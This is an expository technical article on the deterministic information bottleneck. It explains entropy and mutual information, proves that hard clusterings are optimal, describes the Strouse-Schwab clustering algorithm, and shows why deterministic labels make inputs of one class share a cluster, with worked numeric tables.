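# Hard clustering in the deterministic information bottleneck, and what it leaves unsaid about the inputs

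## Entropy, mutual information and the two bottleneck problems

The information bottleneck (IB) is a method from information theory for summarizing data. Given an input X and a related target Y, it looks for a summary T of X that is as small as possible and still predicts Y well. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, explained the idea with recorded speech. A recording holds much besides the words, such as the speaker's accent and the echo of the room. A transcript is orders of magnitude smaller and loses nothing about the words. Earlier theory of lossy compression required a rule, chosen in advance, for which errors matter, and nobody knows the right rule for speech. In the bottleneck, the choice of Y determines what matters, so the summary should keep information about the words if Y is the transcript and about the voice if Y is the speaker's identity.

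Strouse and Schwab (2016), in *The deterministic information bottleneck*, proposed a variant, the DIB, that measures the size of the summary differently. Its best solutions assign each input to exactly one cluster. People who find clusters inside a neural network want to know what they mean, and the DIB is simple enough to prove things about clusters. The proofs need four measures, all in bits.

### Four measures

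An outcome of probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of information, so rare outcomes carry more. Entropy is the average over all outcomes:

H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂ (1/p(x))

Trîmbiţaş (2012), in *Entropy, Relative Entropy, and Mutual Information*, works through a variable that takes the values a, b, c and d with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Its entropy is 1.75 bits, which is also the average number of yes-or-no questions it takes to find the value by asking "is it a?", then "is it b?", then "is it c?". A variable with four values has at most 2 bits of entropy, reached when the values are equally likely, and a certain outcome has none. By the source coding theorem, which Scarlett (2025) states informally in *CS5275 Lecture 8*, lossless compression can bring the average stored length as close to the entropy as one likes, but never below it.

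Conditional entropy, H(X|Y), is the average uncertainty about X that remains after someone learns Y. Trîmbiţaş pairs the variable above, X, with a second variable, Y, that has four equally likely values. For two of them, the probabilities of X are still 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 in some order, so 1.75 bits remain. For the third, all values of X become equally likely and the uncertainty rises to 2 bits. For the fourth, X is certain, so no uncertainty remains. H(X|Y) is the average of 1.75, 1.75, 2 and 0, which is 1.375 bits. A particular value of Y can increase the uncertainty about X, but learning Y never increases it on average.

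Mutual information is the drop in uncertainty:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

In the example, the mutual information is 1.75 − 1.375 = 0.375 bits. Starting from Y gives the same value, 2 − 1.625, since Y has 2 bits of entropy and 1.625 remain once X is known. Mutual information is zero exactly when the two variables are independent, and it never exceeds the entropy of either. The conditional mutual information I(X;T|Y) is the mutual information between X and T within each value of Y, averaged over those values.

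The last measure compares two probability distributions over the same outcomes. The Kullback-Leibler divergence of p from q is

D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log₂ (p(x)/q(x))

For a fair coin p and a coin q that lands heads three times in four, D(p‖q) is 0.2075 bits. With the coins swapped it is 0.1887 bits, so the divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense. According to Scarlett, a compression scheme designed for q wastes D(p‖q) bits per symbol when the data follow p. The divergence is zero only when the distributions match. Mutual information is the divergence between the joint distribution of X and Y and the one they would have if they were independent, so it cannot be negative.

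### The chain from target to summary

The encoder q(t|x) is the rule that produces the summary, giving the probability of each summary t for each input x. It uses only the input and, possibly, random noise unrelated to the target. So once the input is known, the summary and the target are independent, and the three variables form a chain, Y – X – T. Tishby and colleagues stress that this follows from how T is produced and is not a modeling assumption about the data.

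A hidden layer of a neural network fits the same description. Training uses the labels to adjust the weights, but once the weights are fixed, the layer's activity depends only on the input. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (Goldfeld and Polyanskiy, 2020) surveys the research built on treating the layer as T.

The chain has a consequence called the data processing inequality: no processing of X can create information about Y. The proof takes two lines. One can split the information that T carries about the pair (X, Y) in either order:

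I(X;T) + I(Y;T|X) = I(Y;T) + I(X;T|Y)

The chain makes the second term on the left zero, which leaves

I(X;T) = I(Y;T) + I(X;T|Y)

The final term cannot be negative, so I(Y;T) ≤ I(X;T). Swapping T and Y in the same argument gives I(Y;T) ≤ I(X;Y). The identity is more useful than the inequality because it shows that I(X;T) exceeds I(Y;T) by exactly I(X;T|Y). When Y is a class label, I(X;T|Y) is the within-class information, which is what the summary holds about an input beyond its class.

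For example, let Y be a fair bit, let X be a copy of Y that is flipped 10% of the time, and let T be a copy of X with the same error rate. Then I(X;Y) and I(X;T) are both 0.531 bits, but T disagrees with Y 18% of the time, so I(Y;T) is only 0.320 bits. The difference of 0.211 bits is I(X;T|Y), the information T gives about whether X was flipped once Y is known, which is information about X that doesn't help predict Y.

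### Two prices for a summary

The IB asks for the encoder that maximizes

I(Y;T) − β I(X;T)

where β (beta) sets how heavily compression counts. A close relative fixes a budget for I(X;T) and asks for the best prediction within it; the best prediction at every budget traces out a curve, the frontier. That version is older than the name. Asoodeh and Calmon (2020), in *Bottleneck Problems*, trace it to information theory of the 1970s.

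Solutions of the IB are generally soft clusterings, which assign each input to several clusters with different probabilities. The probability is higher for clusters that are already common and lower for those whose distribution over Y is further from the input's own, as measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Asoodeh and Calmon note that geometric closeness plays no part. Two photographs can differ in every pixel and still belong together because they predict the same thing.

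The DIB keeps the prediction term and replaces the other. It maximizes

I(Y;T) − β H(T)

Since I(X;T) = H(T) − H(T|X), the two quantities being minimized differ by H(T|X), the randomness of the encoder. I(X;T) is the lowest rate, in bits per message, at which a sender can specify summaries over a channel, provided the sender can encode long runs of messages together. H(T) measures the information a memory must store, including the randomness added by the encoder.

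A toy example with eight equally likely images, two from each of four classes, shows the gap. Here H(X) is 3 bits, H(Y) is 2 bits, and β is set to 1/2.

| Summary T | I(Y;T) | I(X;T) | H(T) | IB score | DIB score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The image's own number | 2 | 3 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The class | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| The class and a coin toss | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Which of two pairs of classes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
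| A coin toss alone | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 |

The IB score does not penalize random padding, so the class alone and the class with a coin toss attached score the same. Adding the coin toss worsens the DIB score by half a point.

This also happens beyond toy examples. Strouse and Schwab ran algorithms for both problems on randomly generated distributions with 256 inputs and 32 target values. When compression was weighted most heavily, their IB runs tended to spread every input evenly over the clusters, which reduces I(X;T) to zero and maximizes H(T). The compressed summary then had more entropy than the original data. This was partly due to where the search started. When they started the IB with most of the probability on a single cluster, its solutions moved closer to the DIB's but never quite matched them on the DIB objective.

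Tishby and colleagues considered the entropy of the summary in 1999 but set it aside, remarking that it "normally is not what we want to minimize". Strouse and Schwab argue for minimizing it because many users of compression care about the resources a representation takes up. Both positions seem right for their own uses. A receiver on a communication link can do without the random part of the summary. Someone who keeps a cluster number for every customer in a database has to store the whole number, including the random part, and someone who wants to interpret cluster numbers has little use for random ones.

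### Which term β multiplies

From here on, β multiplies the compression term, as in *Caveats for Information Bottleneck in Deterministic Scenarios* (Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk, 2018). A large β means strong compression, and the useful range is 0 to 1. By the data processing inequality, I(Y;T) cannot exceed I(X;T), so when β is above 1 the penalty outweighs any gain in prediction, and the best choice is a constant T, which scores zero. The same holds for the DIB, because I(Y;T) cannot exceed H(T) either.

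Many papers put the weight on prediction instead. Tishby and colleagues minimize I(X;T) − β I(Y;T), and Strouse and Schwab do the same with H(T) in place of I(X;T). Their β is 1/β here. Recent papers still differ. *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation*, a 2026 paper on defending networks against manipulated inputs, puts β on compression, while Park, Fahs and Assaad (2026), in *On the Information Bottleneck for Stable Variables*, put it on prediction. Park and colleagues also show that in their convention every β from 0 to 1 leads to an empty summary. That range is the useful one in the other convention, so a reader who takes β = 0.5 from a paper that weights compression and uses it in one that weights prediction can get an empty summary instead of one that keeps the class.

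### Deterministic labels and deterministic encoders

Labels are deterministic when each input has exactly one correct class, so that Y = f(X) for some function f and H(Y|X) = 0. This seems like a strong assumption, because some handwritten digits are ambiguous. If a hundred people looked at a smudged digit, half might read a 4 and half a 9.

But training usually uses the distribution of the training set, where the smudged image normally occurs once, with one label. Kolchinsky and colleagues point out that this alone makes Y a function of X in the training set, whether or not it is one for handwritten digits in general. Their experiments used the MNIST collection of handwritten digits, which has 60,000 training images in ten classes. If no two images are identical, the identity of a randomly drawn image has about 15.9 bits of entropy, and its label has at most 3.3. The remaining bits, at least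 12.5, describe differences between images of the same class.

Labels are not always deterministic. A dataset may record the votes of several annotators who disagree, and some training recipes use label smoothing, which moves a little probability onto the wrong classes. Kolchinsky and colleagues nonetheless believe that many if not most real classification problems have deterministic labels, and they prove that their main results hold approximately when the labels are nearly deterministic.

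The "deterministic" in "deterministic information bottleneck" (DIB) describes the encoder, not the labels. A deterministic encoder always sends a given input to the same summary, so H(T|X) = 0. When the summary is a cluster number, this is a hard clustering. An encoder can be deterministic when the labels are not, and vice versa. The DIB produced hard clusterings of the inputs in Strouse and Schwab's synthetic data even though the targets were noisy. Kolchinsky and colleagues used MNIST, where the labels were deterministic, but made the encoder random by adding noise to the hidden layer they studied.

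Even the encoder sense has two versions. Asoodeh and Calmon define the DIB as a search among deterministic functions of X, which makes hard clustering part of the definition. Strouse and Schwab allow any random encoder, so they need an argument that hard clusterings are optimal. They call determinism "a result, not a goal" and suggest that "entropic bottleneck" might have been a better name.

Goldfeld and Polyanskiy also call networks deterministic if they compute their layers without noise. In such networks, with common activation functions, tiny variations in a layer's activity can encode the entire input. I(X;T) is then H(X) for discrete inputs and infinite for continuous ones, regardless of what the network has learned. H(T) makes sense to minimize only when the summary T takes discrete values. So to apply either bottleneck to a real-valued hidden layer, researchers have to add noise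 to it or divide its activity into discrete states, and clusters are an obvious choice of states.

Costa, Papatsouma and Markos (2026), in *Sparse clustering via the Deterministic Information Bottleneck algorithm*, used the DIB to cluster 412 bladder cancer samples by gene activity and compared the clusters with known subtypes of the disease. Their target Y was the measured features themselves, so samples with similar measurements had similar targets. A classifier's target is usually just a class name, and the label "border collie" is no closer to "golden retriever" than to "teapot", so classes can be grouped arbitrarily. If the hidden layer of such a network forms clusters, do they show how the inputs are organized, or only which labels people gave them?

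## Proof that a hard clustering solves the deterministic bottleneck

That question arises only if the best summary consists of clusters, which Strouse and Schwab's definition of the DIB does not require. *Hard Clusters Maximize Mutual Information* (Geiger and Amjad, 2016) gives a short proof that a hard clustering is always among the best encoders.

### Every encoder is a mixture of hard clusterings

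With N inputs and M available clusters, an encoder is a table with N rows and M columns. Each row holds the probabilities q(t|x) for one input x, which add up to 1. In a hard clustering, every row has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere.

For two inputs and two clusters, the two inputs' probabilities of going to cluster 1 determine the whole encoder. The possible encoders form a square whose four corners are the hard clusterings. With more inputs or clusters, the square becomes a polytope, a flat-sided shape in higher dimensions, and its corners are still exactly the hard clusterings.

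Any point in a polytope is a weighted average of its corners. Suppose an encoder sends the first input to cluster 1 with probability 0.7 and the second with probability 0.4. Picking a hard clustering at random can give the same table: 40% of the time both inputs go to cluster 1, 30% of the time only the first does, and 30% of the time neither does. Geiger and Amjad cite a theorem that N(M − 1) + 1 hard clusterings, or three in this example, are always enough.

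### The mixture never beats its best ingredient

Call the randomly picked hard clustering J. The pick ignores both X and Y, so J alone carries no information about the target. Now imagine an observer who sees the cluster number T and also knows J. On average, this observer learns as much about Y as the hard clusterings in the mixture provide on average. An observer who sees only T can't learn more than that. So the I(Y;T) of the soft encoder is at most the average I(Y;T) of its ingredients, which is what it means for I(Y;T) to be convex in the encoder. (Geiger and Amjad derive this from the convexity of the Kullback-Leibler divergence.)

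Entropy behaves the opposite way. Not knowing J can only add to the uncertainty about T, so the H(T) of the soft encoder is at least the average of its ingredients. This makes H(T) concave and −βH(T) convex. The DIB objective is then a sum of two convex functions, so it is convex too. The exact gap is

average score of the hard clusterings − score of the soft encoder = I(Y;J|T) + β I(J;T)

and neither term on the right can be negative. An average cannot exceed its largest member, so at least one hard clustering in the mixture scores as well as the soft encoder or better. There are finitely many hard clusterings, so one of them has the highest score, and no soft encoder can exceed it. It isn't necessary to fix the number of clusters beforehand, because a hard clustering of N inputs never occupies more than N.

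Geiger and Amjad use the same argument for a simpler problem, which limits the number of clusters but doesn't penalize entropy. In that problem too, some hard clustering predicts Y as well as any soft one.

### Why the argument fails for the IB

The IB penalizes I(X;T), which is also convex in the encoder. Subtracting it adds a concave term to the convex prediction term, so the sum can peak anywhere in the polytope. Equivalently, the IB score is the DIB score plus β H(T|X), a term that raises the score of random encoders and is zero at every corner.

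The bonus can decide the outcome, as it does for the noisy bit from the previous section, where X is a fair bit and Y differs from it 10% of the time. There are only two inputs, so a hard clustering either keeps them apart or merges them. At β = 1/2 the scores are as follows:

| Summary T | I(Y;T) | I(X;T) | H(T) | IB score | DIB score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X itself | 0.531 | 1 | 1 | 0.031 | 0.031 |
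| X, flipped 5.4% of the time | 0.407 | 0.697 | 1 | 0.059 | −0.093 |
| X, flipped 10% of the time | 0.320 | 0.531 | 1 | 0.054 | −0.180 |

The encoder that flips X about 5.4% of the time is optimal for the IB at this β. This follows from an exact formula for binary variables, which Asoodeh and Calmon trace to Wyner and Ziv. The encoder scores almost twice as high as the best hard clustering on the IB objective, but lower than a constant encoder on the DIB objective.

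The IB has a hard solution when β falls to zero, but Strouse and Schwab point out that it is trivial, because each input gets its own cluster.

### Ties, and caps on entropy

Geiger and Amjad prove that at least one solution is hard, but soft solutions may tie with it. Such ties are easy to find at β = 0, where the coin toss in the earlier example with eight images adds no penalty. The class with the coin toss attached also predicts exactly as well as the class alone.

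When β is positive and every input has nonzero probability, a soft encoder is never optimal. Take an encoder that splits some input between two clusters, and shift the same small amount of that input's probability toward one cluster or the other. Either shift changes the cluster sizes. Entropy is strictly concave in those sizes, so the two shifted encoders score strictly higher on average than the original, and at least one of them is an improvement. Several hard clusterings can tie for the best score, but choosing among them at random for each input scores lower than using one of them throughout.

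The proof depends on a fixed penalty per bit of entropy. In *Pareto-optimal clustering with the primal deterministic information bottleneck*, Tan, Tegmark and Chuang (2022) note that soft clusterings can do better when the problem instead caps H(T). For instance, let X be a fair bit, let Y equal X, and allow at most half a bit of entropy. Keeping the two inputs apart takes a full bit, so the only hard clustering within the cap is the constant, which predicts nothing. But an encoder that always sends 0 to cluster 1, and sends 1 to cluster 2 with probability 0.22, has an entropy of 0.50 bits and gives 0.12 bits about Y. This encoder is a mixture of the constant and the full copy of X, which predicts better but exceeds the cap. Tan and colleagues want hard clusterings anyway, so they restrict the problem to them.

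### Strouse and Schwab's route

Strouse and Schwab derived hard clusterings in a different way, which also gives a method for computing them. The usual approach is to set the derivative of the objective to zero and solve for the encoder. This fails for the DIB because q(t|x) does not appear explicitly in the resulting equation. The failure is expected given the convexity proof, since the maximum lies at a corner, where the derivative need not be zero.

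They got around the problem by putting back some of the IB's bonus for randomness, with a weight α. In the convention used here, the objective becomes

I(Y;T) − β H(T) + αβ H(T|X)

At α = 1 this is the IB and at α = 0 the DIB. Setting the derivative to zero, while keeping each row of the table adding up to 1, now gives

αβ log₂ q(t|x) = β log₂ q(t) − D(p(y|x)‖q(y|t)) + c(x)

The left side comes from the bonus. On the right, the first term comes from the entropy and the second from the prediction term; c(x) is the same for every cluster and makes the probabilities add up to 1. Here p(y|x) is the distribution of the target for input x, and q(y|t) is its average over the inputs in cluster t. Writing s(x,t) for the first two terms on the right, the encoder is

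q(t|x) = 2^(s(x,t)/(αβ)) / Z(x)

where Z(x) again just makes the row add up to 1. With α = 1 this is the soft assignment of the IB. As α shrinks, small differences in s turn into large differences in probability. Suppose β is 1/2 and one cluster's s is higher than another's by 0.1. At α = 1 the input is only 1.15 times as likely to go to the better cluster. At α = 0.1 it is 4 times as likely, and at α = 0.01 about a million times. In the limit, each input goes to a single cluster:

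f(x) = the cluster t with the largest β log₂ q(t) − D(p(y|x)‖q(y|t))

The first term is about size. Recording that an input belongs to cluster t takes log₂(1/q(t)) bits, which is 1 bit if the cluster holds half of the data and 10 bits if it holds a thousandth. The rule charges β for each of those bits, so large clusters attract more inputs, an effect that Strouse and Schwab describe as "rich-get-richer". The divergence measures how badly the cluster's average prediction fits this particular input. (When labels are deterministic, it depends on the input only through its class.)

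The two terms can favor different clusters. Suppose a cluster with half of the data fits an input poorly, with a divergence of 0.6 bits, while a cluster with an eighth of the data fits it perfectly. At β = 1/2 the large cluster scores −0.5 − 0.6 = −1.1 and the small one −1.5, so the input joins the large cluster. At β = 0.1 the scores are −0.7 and −0.3, so it joins the small one.

### A gap in the derivation, and how convexity closes it

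Strouse and Schwab solved the problem for positive α and then let α go to 0. They caution in a footnote that the limit of these solutions need not solve the problem at α = 0, though they would be surprised if it did not.

They were right to be careful, because the equations have solutions that are not optimal. One is the encoder that spreads every input evenly over all M clusters. All clusters have the same size and the same prediction, so s(x,t) is the same for each of them. The even spread therefore satisfies the equations at every α, and it is also the limit as α → 0. This encoder isn't hard, and it has the worst DIB score possible with M clusters, because it keeps no information about Y and has the highest possible entropy.

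This can't happen if one follows the best encoder at each α. The bonus term changes the objective by at most αβ log₂ M bits. This bound goes to 0 as α does, so any limit of best encoders is a best encoder for the DIB.

Geiger and Amjad's proof works directly on the DIB objective, so it needs no limit. Convexity also shows that the best clustering follows the assignment rule. The difference in s between two clusters gives the slope of the objective as an input starts to move from one to the other. A convex function never falls below its tangents, so moving an input fully to an occupied cluster with a higher s would raise the objective by at least as much as the slope predicts. If such a move were possible, the original clustering would not have been the best.

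### The algorithm

The assignment rule depends on the sizes and predictions of the clusters, which in turn depend on the assignments. Strouse and Schwab therefore alternate between them:

1. Start from some hard clustering.
2. Compute the size q(t) and the average prediction q(y|t) of every cluster.
3. Move every input to the cluster with the highest s(x,t).
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the objective barely changes.

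By the tangent argument, no round of moves can lower the objective. A cluster that loses all its inputs never regains any, because the logarithm of its size is then minus infinity. The number of clusters therefore never rises, so Strouse and Schwab start with as many clusters as inputs.

Running the IB algorithm and assigning each input entirely to its most probable cluster at every step gives the same procedure. According to Strouse and Schwab, making these assignments only after the IB algorithm has finished gives a worse clustering in most cases.

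They compared the two algorithms on the random distributions described earlier. The inputs were about equally likely. Some nearly determined the target, while others left it almost completely uncertain. The DIB started with each input in its own cluster, while the IB started with 75% of each input's probability on its own cluster and the rest spread at random over the others.

The two methods predicted Y almost equally well for a given I(X;T), the IB's own measure of compression, but the DIB did far better for a given H(T), especially under strong compression. Requiring hard clusters therefore hurt performance little in these tests. Starting the IB near a single cluster brought its entropy closer to the DIB's, but those runs skipped many of the heavily compressed solutions that the DIB found, and even their least compressed solutions missed some of the available information about Y.

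The DIB was also 2 to 5 times faster. In an earlier version of the paper, which used larger distributions with 1,024 inputs and 1,024 target values, the average run took 6 minutes for the DIB and 171 for the IB. The speed-up evidently depends heavily on the size of the problem and on when the run is stopped. The advantage in entropy is more certain, since the DIB optimizes for it. However, random distributions lack the structure of real data, and Strouse and Schwab called for tests on real datasets.

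### A clustering problem where soft wins

Maximizing mutual information does not always lead to hard clusters. Geiger and Amjad give a counterexample from pairwise clustering, which groups items using data on pairs of them, such as how often one state of a system follows another. A single encoder assigns a cluster number to each member of a pair separately, and the aim is to maximize the mutual information between the two numbers.

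Their example has three items and two clusters. They tried all encoders on a grid, varying each of the three probabilities in steps of 0.025. The best encoder always put the first item in one cluster and the third in the other, and it assigned the second item to the first item's cluster 65% of the time. It reached 0.0316 bits, while the best hard clustering reached 0.0288 bits.

The proof fails here because the encoder acts twice. The soft encoder is still equivalent to a random choice between two hard clusterings, one that groups the second item with the first and one that groups it with the third. But it chooses afresh for each member of the pair, so it sometimes groups the two members differently. This helps in this example, where using one clustering for the first member and the other for the second gives 0.056 bits. The soft encoder gets part of that gain because its random choices sometimes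 produce this combination. If the problem allows two separate encoders, hard clusterings are optimal again, as Geiger and Amjad also prove. The DIB avoids this problem because its encoder acts only once, on X.

### Finding the best clustering

The proof shows that the best encoder is a corner of the polytope but doesn't identify which one, and ten inputs already allow 115,975 hard clusterings. Geiger and Amjad suggest using general methods for maximizing convex functions, but note that the problem remains NP-hard. *The Information Bottleneck and the Privacy Funnel are NP-hard* (Bruno and Vaccaro, 2026) proves the same for the IB.

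Strouse and Schwab's algorithm can stop well short of the optimum. If all inputs start in one cluster, the other clusters stay empty and no input ever moves. For the eight images at β = 1/2, the score is then 0, when 1 is possible. The algorithm can also fail when each input starts in its own cluster. If the inputs are equally likely and no two predict the target in the same way, each input already fits its cluster perfectly and no other cluster is larger, so no input moves, even at values of β for which merging clusters would raise the score.

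Strouse and Schwab, who invented the DIB, dealt with this in *The information bottleneck and geometric clustering* (2017) by adding a second kind of move. Whenever the algorithm converged, they checked whether merging any two clusters would improve the objective. If so, they made the best such merger and resumed the iterations. Costa and colleagues run the algorithm from many random starts and keep the result with the most information about the target. Both methods help, but neither guarantees the best clustering.

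Tan and colleagues checked the iterative algorithm on a problem small enough to search exhaustively. They merged the 26 letters and the space into ten groups, then looked for clusterings of these groups that best predict the next character in English text. The exhaustive search found 94 clusterings on the frontier between entropy and prediction. The iterative algorithm found nine, all of them on the frontier. Tan and colleagues attribute its misses to the objective, since most points on the frontier are not optimal at any β and even a perfect search for the optimum would miss them.

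The proof compares all possible tables of probabilities, but a neural network computes its hidden layer from one set of weights shared by all inputs, so it may be unable to produce many of those tables. Kolchinsky and colleagues give this as one reason their networks might miss the optimum, along with errors in estimating information and the randomness of training. Ordinary training also does not penalize entropy, so if a normally trained network forms clusters, this proof does not explain why.

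## Why inputs with the same label fall into the same cluster

Finding the best clustering is hard in general, but with deterministic labels it takes a few lines of algebra, because the DIB objective depends on very little about each input.

### Only the label distribution counts

The assignment rule depends on an input x only through p(y|x), the distribution of the target for that input. Two inputs with the same p(y|x) therefore get the same s(x,t) for every cluster t. *Why Self-Supervised Encoders Want to Be Normal* (Domb, 2026) shows that merging two inputs loses no information about the target exactly when p(y|x) is the same for both.

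When labels are deterministic, p(y|x) puts all of its probability on the correct class. The MNIST training images then share only ten distributions, one per digit, so the objective does not distinguish a thin, slanted 7 from a thick, upright one.

So I(Y;T) and H(T) depend only on what share of each class goes to each cluster. A hard clustering that puts half of the sevens in cluster 1 and half in cluster 2 gets the same score as an encoder that assigns each seven to one of those clusters at random with equal probability. If we treat the classes as the inputs, this is a soft encoder. The previous section showed that a soft encoder is never optimal when β is positive, so an optimal clustering puts each class in a single cluster.

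The cost of splitting a class is easy to calculate. The entropy of the summary has two parts:

H(T) = I(Y;T) + H(T|Y)

Substituting this into the DIB objective gives

I(Y;T) − β H(T) = (1 − β) I(Y;T) − β H(T|Y)

For a hard clustering, H(T|Y) equals the within-class information I(X;T|Y). (For a random encoder, H(T|Y) also includes the encoder's randomness.) This within-class information doesn't help predict Y, and each bit of it lowers the score by β. This is why, in the earlier example with eight images, using the image's own number as T scored half a point less than using its class.

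A union-of-classes clustering, in which T = g(Y), avoids this cost entirely. The class determines the cluster, so H(T|Y) = 0 and I(Y;T) = H(T). The input determines the class, so it determines the cluster too, which makes H(T|X) = 0 and I(X;T) = H(T). Hence

H(T) = I(Y;T) = I(X;T), and I(X;T|Y) = 0

The converse holds as well. If I(Y;T) = H(T), then H(T|Y) = 0, so T must be a function of Y.

When labels are noisy, these equalities no longer hold, but the grouping stays the same. In an example from Domb, four equally likely inputs form two pairs, and the inputs within a pair have the same label distribution. If the labels are deterministic, a summary that records the pair has 1 bit of entropy and gives 1 bit about the label. If each label is wrong 10% of the time, the same pairs remain the natural clusters, but the summary gives only 0.531 bits about the label. The other 0.469 bits of its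 entropy are within-class information, because the label no longer determines which pair the input came from.

### What each β selects

For β strictly between 0 and 1, the rewritten objective, (1 − β) I(Y;T) − β H(T|Y), is highest when I(Y;T) is as large as possible and H(T|Y) is zero. Only the class copy, up to renaming its clusters, achieves both, and it scores (1 − β) H(Y). At β = 1 the prediction term vanishes, and every clustering whose clusters are unions of classes scores 0, from the class copy to a single cluster. Above 1, a single cluster is best. At β = 0, any summary that determines the class is optimal, even one that gives each image its own number.

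Kolchinsky and colleagues prove the results for β from 0 to 1 and conclude that varying β cannot trace out the trade-off between compression and prediction. For a dataset with ten classes, the optimal solution has ten clusters at both β = 0.01 and β = 0.99. At β = 1, any number of clusters from one to ten is optimal, so varying β cannot single out a solution with three clusters.

The IB objective has the same problem, and Kolchinsky and colleagues note that this can be convenient. If the goal is the most compressed summary that still predicts the class perfectly, β needs no tuning. But the class copy's lead over a single cluster shrinks as β approaches 1. With four equally likely classes and β = 0.99, the class copy scores 0.02 and a single cluster scores 0, so a small error in estimating information could reverse their order.

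### A frontier with steps

A graph of I(Y;T) against H(T) shows the reason for the failure. No summary can lie above the diagonal I(Y;T) = H(T) or above the horizontal line I(Y;T) = H(Y). The class copy sits at the corner where these two lines meet. To the right of it, the frontier is flat because extra entropy can't improve a perfect prediction.

To the left of the corner, the frontier touches the diagonal only at clusterings where every cluster is a union of whole classes, because only these have H(T|Y) = 0. With finitely many classes, there are finitely many such points. Between them the frontier drops below the diagonal, which gives it what Kolchinsky and colleagues call a "step-like" structure.

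With I(X;T) on the horizontal axis, the IB's frontier follows the diagonal all the way to the corner, without steps. An encoder can reach every point on this line by outputting the class with some probability and a fixed symbol otherwise, as that probability varies from 0 to 1. These random choices add to H(T) but not to I(X;T), so the same encoder falls below the diagonal on the DIB's graph.

Maximizing the weighted objective is equivalent to lowering a line of slope β until it first touches the frontier. The clusterings whose clusters are unions of classes all lie on one line of slope 1. The lowered line touches only the corner if β is less than 1, only the origin if β is greater than 1, and all of these clusterings if β is exactly 1.

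Tan and colleagues describe an extreme case in which each input is its own class and the class sizes are random. Every clustering then lies on the frontier, because a clustering with more entropy always predicts the class better. Except at β = 1, where all the clusterings tie, optimizing the weighted objective gives only two of them: one cluster per class, or a single cluster for all inputs.

This also affects a method for choosing the number of clusters. Strouse and Schwab suggest looking for a kink (a sharp bend) in the curve of optimal solutions, because a solution at a kink stays optimal over a wide range of β. This worked for them on points scattered in a plane. With deterministic labels, however, the curve from the origin to the class copy is a straight line, so merging classes never produces a kink, even when the merger is natural. Tan and colleagues saw this when clustering the elements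 of two 16-element algebraic groups, where the target was the product of two elements. The clusterings that matched subgroups reached the diagonal and stood out on the full frontier, but their kink angle was zero.

### A cap on entropy gives different solutions

One could instead cap H(T) and look for the best prediction within that limit. If the cap equals the entropy of some clustering that keeps every class whole, that clustering is optimal, because a summary's information about the label can't exceed H(T). If the cap falls between two such entropies, the best summary may split a class.

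The previous section gave one example, a fair bit with a cap of half a bit. The table extends it to two equally likely classes with many images each, where one class stays in cluster 1 and a growing share of the other moves to cluster 2:

| Share of the other class in cluster 2 | H(T) | I(Y;T) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 22% | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| 43% | 0.75 | 0.26 |
| 63% | 0.90 | 0.43 |
| 88% | 0.99 | 0.73 |
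| 100% | 1 | 1 |

The prediction rises slowly at first and very steeply at the end, so the step is rounded instead of square. With a cap of 0.99 bits, the only allowed clustering that keeps every class whole is a single cluster, which predicts nothing, while splitting a class gives 0.73 bits about the label. The split can be entirely hard, and it makes no difference which 88% of that class's images move.

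The same happens with more classes. For four equally likely classes and an entropy cap of 1.75 bits, the best clustering that keeps each class whole merges two classes and gives 1.5 bits of information about the label. Moving 22% of one of the merged classes into its own cluster raises the entropy to the cap and gives 1.56 bits.

Steps with flat tops do appear if the encoder has to be hard and every class has only one input, because no class can then be split between clusters. In real datasets, where classes have thousands of members, a hard clustering need not be a function of the label. The weighted objective forces the encoder to be hard and to depend only on the label, but a cap enforces neither property.

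### Squaring the entropy

To reach the points that the weighted objective misses, Kolchinsky and colleagues propose squaring the entropy and maximizing

I(Y;T) − β H(T)²

Under this objective, the penalty for entropy increases at a rate of 2βH(T) per bit, which rises as H(T) grows. Along the diagonal, each extra bit of entropy adds one bit of prediction, so adding entropy improves the objective until the penalty rate reaches 1, at H(T) = 1/(2β).

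Completing the square makes this exact:

I(Y;T) − β H(T)² = 1/(4β) − β (H(T) − 1/(2β))² − H(T|Y)

The right-hand side has two penalties, one for missing the ideal entropy and one for anything in T that the class doesn't determine. A clustering avoids both if each cluster is a union of classes and its entropy is exactly 1/(2β). It then scores 1/(4β), and any T that fails either condition scores lower. If 1/(2β) is larger than H(Y), the best T is a copy of the class.

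For four equally likely classes, there are 15 ways to group the classes, which fall into five types:

| Sizes of the groups | Number of groupings | H(T) = I(Y;T) = I(X;T) | Weighted score at β = 1/2 | β for which H(T) is ideal | Best of the 15 under the squared objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | none | β above 1.233 |
| 3, 1 | 4 | 0.811 | 0.406 | 0.616 | 0.552 to 1.233 |
| 2, 2 | 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 to 0.552 |
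| 2, 1, 1 | 6 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.333 | 0.286 to 0.4 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.25 | β below 0.286 |

The weighted score at β = 1/2 is half the entropy, so the class copy scores best, as it does at every β between 0 and 1. Under the squared objective, each type of grouping scores best over its own range of β. Groupings of the same type score exactly the same.

The last column compares only the 15 groupings with each other. Kolchinsky and colleagues prove that a point with the ideal entropy is the unique optimum "assuming it exists", but for most β no such point exists. The objective is no longer convex in the encoder, so the proof that rules out splitting a class does not apply.

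In part of this example, splitting a class scores higher than keeping every class whole. At β = 1.3, the best grouping that keeps classes whole is a single cluster, which scores 0. Moving 8% of one class to its own cluster and leaving everything else together gives an H(T) of 0.141 bits and an I(Y;T) of 0.041 bits, for a score of 0.015. The marginal penalty on entropy starts at zero, so splitting a small enough part of a class off from a single cluster always raises the score. A single cluster is therefore never optimal at any finite β.

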